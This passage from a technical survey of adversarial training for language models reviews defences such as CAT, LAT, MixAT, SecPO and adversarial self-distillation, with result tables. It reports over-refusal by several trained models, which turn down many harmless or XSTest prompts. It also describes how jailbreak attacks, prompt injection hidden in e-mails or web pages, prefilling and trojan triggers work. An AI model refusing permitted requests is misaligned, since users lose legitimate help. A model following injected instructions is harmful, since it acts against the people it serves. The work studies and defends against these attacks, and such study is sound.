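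Generating one adversarial example by changing embeddings takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. The often-quoted 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests with GCG and two attacks that write readable prompts. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. They also counted how many of 40 harmless requests each model answered:

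| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

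Protection against GCG was strong on all three models, but CAT did little against PAIR on Mistral and nothing on Phi-3. A measured rate of 0 out of 40 could also plausibly come from a true rate of up to about 7%. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests.

The harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", have the same imperative style as the harmful training data. They revealed unnecessary refusals that the usual knowledge tests missed, because those tests leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 multiple-choice questions, a CAT-trained Zephyr model refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308, while the original Zephyr model refused none.

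An ablation shows that the perturbations matter. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAPO training without them changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request, on both Gemma and Phi-3. A single large gradient step on δ worked about as well as ten small ones against GCG, but reduced ordinary performance somewhat more.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Split the model into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. The objective is

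min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may trigger a failure that is hard to reach by editing text. They call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks because latent attacks can produce activations that no input could. But if the perturbation is limited to a norm ball, the attack is a relaxation only if that ball contains the activations of every permitted text, and a small ball may miss many of them.

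On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT did only slightly better than embedding training, improving a combined measure of ordinary and robust performance by 1.1% on adversarial texts written by people. Casper and colleagues also planted trojans in the chatbot Llama-2-7B, so that certain trigger words made it output nonsense, and then tried to remove the trojans without using the triggers. LAT did better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, both methods strengthened the trojans, as did training with random perturbations.

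That version of LAT was untargeted: it searched only for perturbations that made the correct output less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted search for activations that produce a specific harmful reply. The search perturbs only the activations at the prompt's positions, usually in four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit for each layer. Untargeted LAT matched this method under some attacks and did much worse under others.

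One experiment on Llama-3-8B compared plain refusal training with a combination of refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT. The attacks included prefilling, which writes the beginning of the model's reply, and GCG combined with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | Score on knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
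| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding perturbations and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement, except under PAIR, where it made the model worse. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of LAT and the embedding perturbations. On Llama-2, where Sheshadri and colleagues tested the two separately, adding LAT gave the best average robustness. The combination took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Manual testing still found prompts that got harmful replies from the Llama-3 model.

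### An explanation from in-context learning

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why moving embeddings should protect against changes to the input. They replace the chatbot with a model simple enough to analyse. Its prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a linear rule y = w·x, followed by a new x whose y it must predict. Both w and the x vectors come from normal distributions, and w changes from prompt to prompt. The model multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W and then applies one layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax).

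During training, the adversary may move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time it may instead move the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. The robust risk R is half the expected squared error under the worst such move.

The training problem has no convenient solution, so Fu and Wang bound its loss from above by a sum of four terms and minimise that instead. They assume that training follows a continuous gradient flow from a symmetric starting point, and that embeddings have no more dimensions than inputs. The singular values σ₁, …, σ_d of W measure how much it stretches different directions. Their main theorem says

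R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where O hides constants. The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger training radius lowers the first term if W stays the same. A longer suffix or a larger ρ raises it. For example, with 100 examples, moving the last ten by up to 10 each raises the first term by 10%.

The theorem supports the practice of CAT less strongly than this suggests. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, which may change with ε. Also, ε⁴ matters only when ε is comparable to the smallest singular value. If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it from 0 to 0.05 lowers the term by only 0.0006%.

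The O(1) term does not shrink, and it can hide what the model loses by becoming robust. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction approaches zero as ε grows with W fixed. A model that always predicts zero is unaffected by changes to its examples because it no longer learns from them.

The bound suggests that W should have no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

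β × Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean singular value. They tested it on six chatbots with six attacks, repeating each attack five times. Usefulness is the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model:

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
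| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but somewhat less robust. On the other four models, it made both attacks less successful but also reduced usefulness. This trade-off looks favourable on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but on Llama-3.1 usefulness fell by 16 points while robustness improved by about one point.

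These results are weak evidence for the penalty itself. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and this change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser rescaling gradients.

### When robustness carries over to text

Robustness in embedding space guarantees robustness to word swaps if the set of embeddings contains every permitted swap and the model is correct on the entire set. A convex hull of the permitted words' embeddings always meets the first condition. A ball around each word meets it if the radius ε is at least the distance to the furthest permitted substitute. Verifying the second condition requires the exact maximum of the loss over the set or a proven upper bound on it, which gradient search does not provide.

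CAT's balls are far too small to contain most token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding in their main description (an appendix lists 0.3 for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3), whereas two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.41 times that length apart. A GCG suffix is outside the set at any radius, because it adds tokens and δ only moves the embeddings of those already in the prompt. Since training did not cover the attack, the protection against GCG must come from something more general that the model learned, such as refusing whenever it recognises the harmful request.

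To link embedding attacks to text attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of four models, since with four points the two-sided p-value is one minus the correlation. All were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The two kinds of robustness rose together in this family, but the correlation doesn't show that they do so under other attacks or training methods. The measured attack success rates are stronger evidence. For example, one adaptive attack succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3 and on none after CAT or CAPO.

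So the evidence is better for chatbots than for classifiers. This may be because a chatbot can give the same refusal to a wide range of harmful prompts, while a sentiment classifier has to react to some small changes and ignore others. Even for chatbots the transfer is incomplete, as PAIR's results on Mistral show, and rewritten prompts can still defeat CAT. Continuous search gave a negative result in the work on SecPO, a later training method. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT adds some attacks on real tokens to continuous training, with a similar running time.

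## Searching real text for the worst case during training

Unlike a search over embeddings, a search over real text produces only inputs that an attacker could send, but it costs far more. Since exact search is NP-hard in general, most methods use some version of a greedy loop:

1. Propose edits to the current text.
2. Run the current model on every edited text and measure the loss.
3. Keep the text with the highest loss.
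4. Repeat until the model fails or the budget runs out.
5. Update the model on the resulting text.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. With twenty words and eight synonyms for each, the first round has 160 candidates, and three rounds have 456 in total if each word may change only once. That is far fewer than the 596,001 texts in the full set, but PGD training on CIFAR-10 takes only seven gradient steps per image.

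### Word swaps and character edits

HotFlip, a 2018 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses a gradient to decide which edits to try. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing the symbol there, with embedding e, by one with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · g

Suppose "good" has the embedding (0, 0) and the gradient g of the loss at that position is (0.2, −0.5). Swapping in "fine", at (3, 0), should raise the loss by 0.6, and swapping in "great", at (0, 4), should lower it by 2, so the search tries "fine" first. One forward and one backward pass give g at every position, enough to rank all 160 swaps. Running the model on the five highest-ranked swaps takes five more forward passes, for a total of seven passes.

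The estimate is unreliable when the two embeddings are far apart, which helps explain why it did badly on its own in the experiments by Lei and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that using embedding gradients to rank characters works only for models that process text character by character.

A2T, a word-swap method designed for training, uses the gradient to order the words and then tries substitutes one word at a time. In the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, training with A2T still took about twenty times as long as ordinary training and added little robustness.

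Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, edits characters and needs no gradients:

1. List every position where a character could change or a new one could go. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 of them.
2. Put a space in each position in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and measure the loss.
3. Keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
4. Try every character of the alphabet, and deletion, at each of these positions, and keep the text with the highest loss.
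5. Stop if the classifier is now wrong. Otherwise start again from the new text, up to the permitted number of edits.

"The film was good" has 35 positions. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, each edit takes 35 + 20 × 28 = 595 forward passes, compared with 980 for trying every edit. The saving grows with length. For a text of 844 characters, each edit takes 2,249 passes instead of 47,292.

For training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed one edit per text and used TRADES, an objective that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changes in the model's output under attack. They trained BERT on short film reviews and compared Charmer with TextGrad, a gradient-based search over word swaps. The last two columns give the success rates of Charmer with one edit and of TextFooler:

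| Training | Accuracy | Character edits succeed | Word swaps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Charmer training raised accuracy under a one-character attack from about 33% to about 69%, if the attack success rates count only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack. It lowered ordinary accuracy by five points and gave no protection against word swaps. The test used the same attack as the training, so it does not show how well the model would resist a different search over the same edits.

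### From one attack to several

Searching for a prompt that defeats a chatbot takes far longer than searching for a typo that fools a classifier. R2D2, the training method in *HarmBench* (2024), spreads the search over many updates by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model. It refreshes 20% of the pool every 50 steps.

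Five GCG steps from a fresh start would probably achieve little. With the pool, GCG can start from prompts it has already optimized. The run makes 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps, an average of 111 for each place in the pool, but many of these steps targeted earlier versions of the model.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of cases against the R2D2 model and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. These are different models, so the gap does not measure R2D2's effect. *HarmBench* also reports that R2D2 improved robustness to every attack compared with the same kind of model trained without it, but helped less against some attacks than others. It suggests that training may need several different attacks.

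*MixAT* (2025) combines rewritten prompts with the embedding perturbations of CAT. If R(x) is a set of rewrites of the harmful request x, the uncertainty set is

U(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

where x′ + δ means the embeddings of x′ moved by δ. The rewrites come from PAP, an attack that rewords requests using a list of predefined strategies. For each batch, MixAT starts from the rewrites with probability α and from the plain requests otherwise. It then runs the gradient search on δ and updates the model with the same three losses as CAT. The rewriting moves the centre of the ball to a place that small perturbations of the original request would not reach.

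A variant called DualAT trains on rewrites and perturbed plain requests in separate batches, so U(x) is the union of R(x) and the ball around x. The table shows attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. In the "any" column, a request counts as broken if at least one attack in the full test succeeded. XSTest is a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written attacks | Any | Harmless requests answered | XSTest answered |
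|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| PAP rewrites only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
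| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained on but remained vulnerable to rewording. Training only on rewrites protected against rewording but not against the attack R2D2 stopped. Training on both kinds of change removed most of the remaining vulnerability, and this matters more than how MixAT combines them. The attack figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test requests, so DualAT and MixAT probably differ by three requests in the "any" column. MixAT's clearer advantage is refusing fewer safe prompts.

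That advantage was smaller on Llama3-8B, where MixAT answered 40.0% of the XSTest prompts, DualAT 32.8% and the undefended model 98.0%. Training on GCG prompts as well as the rewrites took eight times as much compute.

### An attacker model and a judge

Language models can also propose the edits and score them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail or web page. The agent receives the user's request and the untrusted material in separately labelled messages. Label invariance for inserted text here means that the agent should reply as if the injected instructions were absent.

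Each training example contains a request, some data and a second, unrelated task to inject into the data. The wanted reply is the undefended model's answer to the request without the injection, and the unwanted reply is its answer to the injected task. The search for a strong injection works as follows:

1. Start eight separate searches, each wrapping the injected task in a different template.
2. Insert each candidate at the beginning or end of the data and run the current model.
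3. Have a judge model score each reply from 1 to 10 for progress towards the injected task, and suggest improvements.
4. Have an attacker model rewrite each candidate in light of recent attempts and the judge's comments.
5. After 30 rounds, train on the highest-scoring of the 8 × 30 = 240 candidates, whether or not it succeeded.

This search maximises the judge's score, while the update lowers a different quantity, the training loss. Danskin's theorem would therefore not justify the update even if the search were exact.

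The search requires about 4.6 million replies from the model being trained for 19,157 examples. Chen and colleagues ran all the searches in a batch in parallel, and training the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. These figures exclude the computation for the attacker and judge, which were Gemini models accessed over the internet.

Chen and colleagues decided against a gradient-based search over tokens because the fastest such attacks take about one GPU-minute per example, which would be about 319 GPU-hours for the whole dataset. The eight GPUs that ran the model for the search they chose used 144 GPU-hours, a little under half as much.

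### The search and the loss

The comparison method is Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on fixed injection templates. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, like CAPO, trains on pairs of wanted and unwanted replies. Chen and colleagues changed both the injections and the loss.

Let a be the log-probability of the wanted reply minus that of the unwanted one, according to the model in training and with the injection present. Let r be the same difference for the undefended model. Both losses then have the form

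−log σ(β(a − r))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. DPO computes r with the injection present. The SecPO loss computes it without the injection, so the model has to prefer the wanted reply as strongly as the undefended model does when nobody attacks it.

For a given example, the gradients of both losses point in the same direction but have different weights, equal to σ(−β(a − r)) up to a common factor. Suppose r is −20 with the injection (DPO) and 60 without it (SecPO). When training has raised a to 20, the weight is 0.018 under DPO and 0.982 under SecPO. DPO therefore changes the model little on this example, because the model already does much better than the undefended one, while SecPO still gives the example nearly full weight. The difference is largest for injections that strongly affected the undefended model.

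The resulting models were tested against three attacks not used in training. Genetic evolves a population of injections, TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, and PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Genetic or TAP counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts works, and PISmith if any of ten does. Usefulness is measured as the average score on six benchmarks without attacks.

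| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Genetic | TAP | PISmith | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO, fixed templates (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
| DPO, searched injections | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| SecPO loss, searched injections | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 47.5% |

The search lowered the average attack success rate from 89.6% to 28.2%, and the new loss lowered it further to 10.5%. Neither noticeably reduced average usefulness. Genetic and TAP, like the training search, use a language model to rewrite injections in response to scores, so the PISmith result is better evidence that the robustness extends to new attacks.

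The table does not include a model trained with the SecPO loss on fixed templates, so it does not show how well the loss works without the search. Chen and colleagues tested that combination on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, using the fixed attacks of AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The new loss alone lowered the attack success rate from 4.8% to 1.1%, and training on better injections alone lowered it to zero, but these attacks are weak.

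The loss did not help against every attack either. With searched injections in both cases, replacing DPO with SecPO lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the success rate of another attack with access to the model's embeddings went from 9.7% to 10.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the text search with a continuous one. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injection, took five or ten gradient steps to make the unwanted reply more likely, then updated the model with DPO. They tested three placements of the embeddings with each number of steps. Fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time against the six resulting models, compared with 1.8% against Meta-SecAlign, which trains without any search.

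Increasing the number of steps from five to ten improved security at every placement but reduced usefulness. Usefulness was lowest with ten steps and the embeddings between sentences. That model scored 25.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 69.7% on school mathematics problems, while Meta-SecAlign scored 46.7% and 84.4%.

This negative result is fairly narrow. Chen and colleagues used one model, one learning rate and only the DPO loss, and the reported security test consisted of fixed templates, which resemble Meta-SecAlign's training data. The result shows that adding a continuous search to an existing method can do harm, but a better-tuned version might still work.

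### Fixed paraphrases and stored attacks

Developers can avoid searching during training by generating the altered texts in advance. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences from a document before an agent reads it. For each pair of a document and an injection, they asked a language model for 21 rewrites, three in each of seven styles. They generated this corpus once, dropped duplicates and unusable replies, and used it for every training run.

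This procedure doesn't adapt to the classifier's current weaknesses. The classifier also learns from the whole corpus, so training lowers an average loss instead of a maximum. Running the current classifier on all 21 rewrites of an injection and keeping the one with the highest loss would give an exact inner maximum over a small set, but it would require 21 evaluations per injection.

Liu and colleagues compared the corpus with a true inner search, although not one over text. Its rival takes one gradient step on the classifier's input features for each malicious sentence and recomputes this for every batch. The weight α sets the share of the loss that comes from altered examples. The attack in this table rewrites injections over six rounds using feedback from the defended agent, and AgentDojo is another benchmark for agents that use tools:

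| Training of the detector | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Gradient step, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Gradient step, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

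The two methods made similar trades between security and usefulness. On AgentDojo, the fixed paraphrases halved the attack success rate and lowered usefulness by seven points, which is a reasonable trade. On AgentDyn, the same setting lowered usefulness by more than ten points and improved security by about two. The detector itself provides most of the protection, since attacks succeeded in 52.5% of AgentDojo cases without any defence.

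SecPO's stored injections are a compromise between a fixed corpus and a live search. Chen and colleagues saved the injections their search found while training the 8B Llama model and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B. They ran no search against the Qwen model, and training took 7 hours on 8 H200 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours instead of 288.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | TAP | PISmith | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
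| Undefended | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| DPO, fixed templates (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| DPO, stored injections | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| SecPO loss, stored injections | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 89.1% |

With DPO, the Qwen model trained on stored injections was much more vulnerable to Genetic and TAP than the Llama model trained with live search, but less vulnerable to PISmith. With the SecPO loss, the two models were almost equally vulnerable to Genetic and TAP. Chen and colleagues did not run a live search against the Qwen model, so it is unknown how much robustness is lost by reusing old attacks.

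SecOPD, a related method for models that reason before answering, provides a cleaner test of the stored injections. Chen and colleagues trained with it on two datasets that differed only in their injections. Replacing simple templates with the optimised injections lowered the success rate of the Genetic attack from 86.7% to 34.4% and that of PISmith from 9.0% to 0.4%. Injections found against one model can therefore be much better than simple templates for training another.

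The protection also extended to agents, although training had used only single requests. On 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts each, the Genetic attack succeeded in 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and in 8.8% with SecPO (seven cases, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). Many of the remaining successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.

### When the update is the bottleneck

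A strong search for attacks helps little if the model learns too little from them. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue that this happens when a chatbot is trained to answer attacked prompts with a prescribed refusal. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Raising the probability of "Sorry, I can't do that" trains the model at the start of its reply and at each point within that sentence. It only indirectly affects what the model does after it has begun to comply.

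Their first proposition makes this precise. Suppose a reply begins with a certain compliant opening in 0.1% of cases, and training never reaches any point after that opening. Two models can then have the same training loss even if one always turns back to a refusal after the opening and the other never does. The models' overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would barely distinguish them. An attacker who makes the opening likely, or writes it into the reply, would see the difference immediately.

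The proof assumes that a model's next-token probabilities at different points can vary independently. In a real network, these probabilities depend on shared parameters, so training at one point also changes the probabilities at others. The proposition therefore shows what the loss leaves undetermined, but only experiments can show how a trained model behaves at those points.

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains the model on its own replies:

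1. Attack the current model with several methods and keep the prompts that succeed.
2. Let the model, called the student, answer these prompts.
3. At every token of each answer, compute the next-token probabilities of the teacher, a frozen copy of the model that has the original request in place of the attacked one.
4. If a judge finds the answer harmful, move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those points.
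5. Keep the student close to the frozen copy on harmless prompts.
6. Make the updated student the new teacher and repeat.

As with the SecPO loss, the training target is the model's own behaviour without the attack. For Llama-3-8B, the teacher also receives a statement that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse it.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the reverse KL divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over possible tokens, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. If the student continues a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and switches to a refusal with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or about 1.15. It is large because the student assigns a high probability to a continuation that is unlikely under the teacher.

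If K is the total expected divergence over the rest of the reply, the student's chance of recovering differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2). For example, if K = 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. But K is summed over tokens, so an average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives K = 2. The bound is then 1, which is the largest difference possible.

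Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared ASD with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which widens the range of harmful prompts used in training. They tested both on 100 harmful requests that ASD had not trained on. "Any" counts requests broken by at least one of five attacks:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 91% | 92% | 100% | 84.0% |
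| | DAT | 6% | 35% | 44% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 0% | 3% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 2% | 38% | 47% | 42.4% |
| | ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD was more robust overall on both models, but on Qwen it refused more than two-thirds of the safe XSTest prompts. ASD's training prompts came from the same kinds of attack used in the test, including PAIR, where its lead over DAT was largest. The lead may come partly from the training attacks rather than the new update.

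After one round of training on Llama, with harmless prompts included in both cases, the ASD model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts, while a model given ordinary training on fixed refusals answered 40.4%. However, the two models had reached different levels of robustness, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the result does not establish ASD as the better method. After three rounds of refusal training, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts.

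There is better evidence that training on fixed refusals produces a narrow response. In 100,000 replies to harmful requests, the DAT-trained Qwen model gave the same answer 99.66% of the time, whereas almost every reply from the ASD model was different. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also forced both models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. With eight such tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly, while the ASD model still refused directly in a substantial share of cases. However, the DAT model rarely complied. It usually stopped or produced repetitive nonsense, so its lack of refusals was less dangerous in this test than it might seem.

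## Worst cases over the distribution of prompts

The methods described so far start from a list of training examples and look for a bad version of each one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the adversary choose the probability distribution from which the examples come:

min over θ of [ max over Q in A(P) of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] ]

Here P is the training distribution, and the ambiguity set A(P) contains the distributions Q that the adversary may substitute for P. For a chatbot, Q might contain more requests of a rare kind than P does, or requests that P lacks. The robust risk is the special case in which the adversary may only replace each x with a member of U(x), so the largest expected loss is the average of the worst loss for each x.

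### Moving examples: Wasserstein balls

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of changing the example z₀ into z. The Wasserstein distance W(Q, P) is the lowest average cost of any plan that moves probability between examples to turn P into Q. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ. Assigning an infinite cost to label changes keeps the label y fixed.

Because ρ limits the average change across texts, the adversary can change some texts more than others. If ρ limits the average edit distance to 0.5, the adversary may make five edits to a tenth of the texts and none to the rest. An edit-distance ball instead limits the number of edits to each text.

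Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn the search over distributions into a separate search for each example:

max over W(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[L(θ, z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ(θ, z₀)] }

φ(θ, z₀) = max over z of { L(θ, z) − γ·c(z, z₀) }

The number γ is the penalty for moving an example by one unit of transport cost, and it is fixed before training. For each example, training takes gradient steps on z to increase the loss minus the total penalty, without projecting onto a ball, and then updates θ at the resulting z.

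Suppose two examples each have a single number as input and a loss of 0.3. The loss rises linearly with the input, with slope 1 for the first example and 3 for the second. Let the cost be the squared distance and γ be 5. The adversary moves the first input by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, so the losses become 0.4 and 1.2. The average cost is 0.05 and the average loss is 0.8. If each input instead had its own ball with a squared radius of 0.05, the average loss would reach only about 0.75.

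The penalty also makes the inner search easier. If the gradient of the loss with respect to z changes slowly enough and γ is large enough, the penalised loss is strongly concave in z. It curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single maximum that gradient steps find quickly. This removes the ties that caused problems with Danskin's theorem. In Cevher's example with the loss θδ, a penalty of γδ² changes the worst case near zero from |θ| to θ²/(4γ), whose gradient at zero is zero. A slightly inaccurate search only adds a fixed error to the convergence bound that Sinha and colleagues prove.

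The dual formula also yields a certificate. For any ρ, the worst expected loss over the ball around the true data distribution is, with high probability, at most

γρ + (average of φ over the training data) + (an error term for the finite sample)

Without the last term, the certificate for the two examples at ρ = 0.05 is 5 × 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.8, which is exact. At ρ = 0.1 it is 1.05, while the true worst average is about 1.01. In general, the bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the adversary's changes in training. The omitted error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples but grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots.

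Their experiments used smooth activations, because finding the worst case is NP-hard with ReLU units. On MNIST, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the search had no guarantee on the other 2%. All the trained models had at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed images, and the new method resisted small PGD attacks better than PGD training did. It did worse than other methods against large attacks, where γ has to be small and the concavity disappears. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

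For a finite set of texts, the dual formula still holds when an edit distance measures the change to each text, because the formula requires only continuity, and every function on a finite set is continuous. But strong concavity has no counterpart for words, so the search is generally as hard as before. The additive classifier is again an exception. In "the film was good", replacing "good" with "fine" lowered the score by 0.7, and replacing "film" with "picture" lowered it by 0.2. An adversary who minimizes the score plus a penalty of 0.5 per replaced word makes only the first change.

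### Reweighting examples: f-divergence balls

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(Q/P) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. The ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r.

In an f-divergence ball around P, Q must have zero probability wherever P does. Since the training data are a finite list, the adversary can only reweight the examples in it. If every request in the list is in the present tense, no distribution in the ball includes a past-tense request, however large r is. A distribution in a Wasserstein ball can include one if the radius is large enough to allow the rewrite.

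For a KL ball, the search over distributions reduces to a search for one number, λ:

max over KL(Q‖P) ≤ r of E_Q[L] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] }

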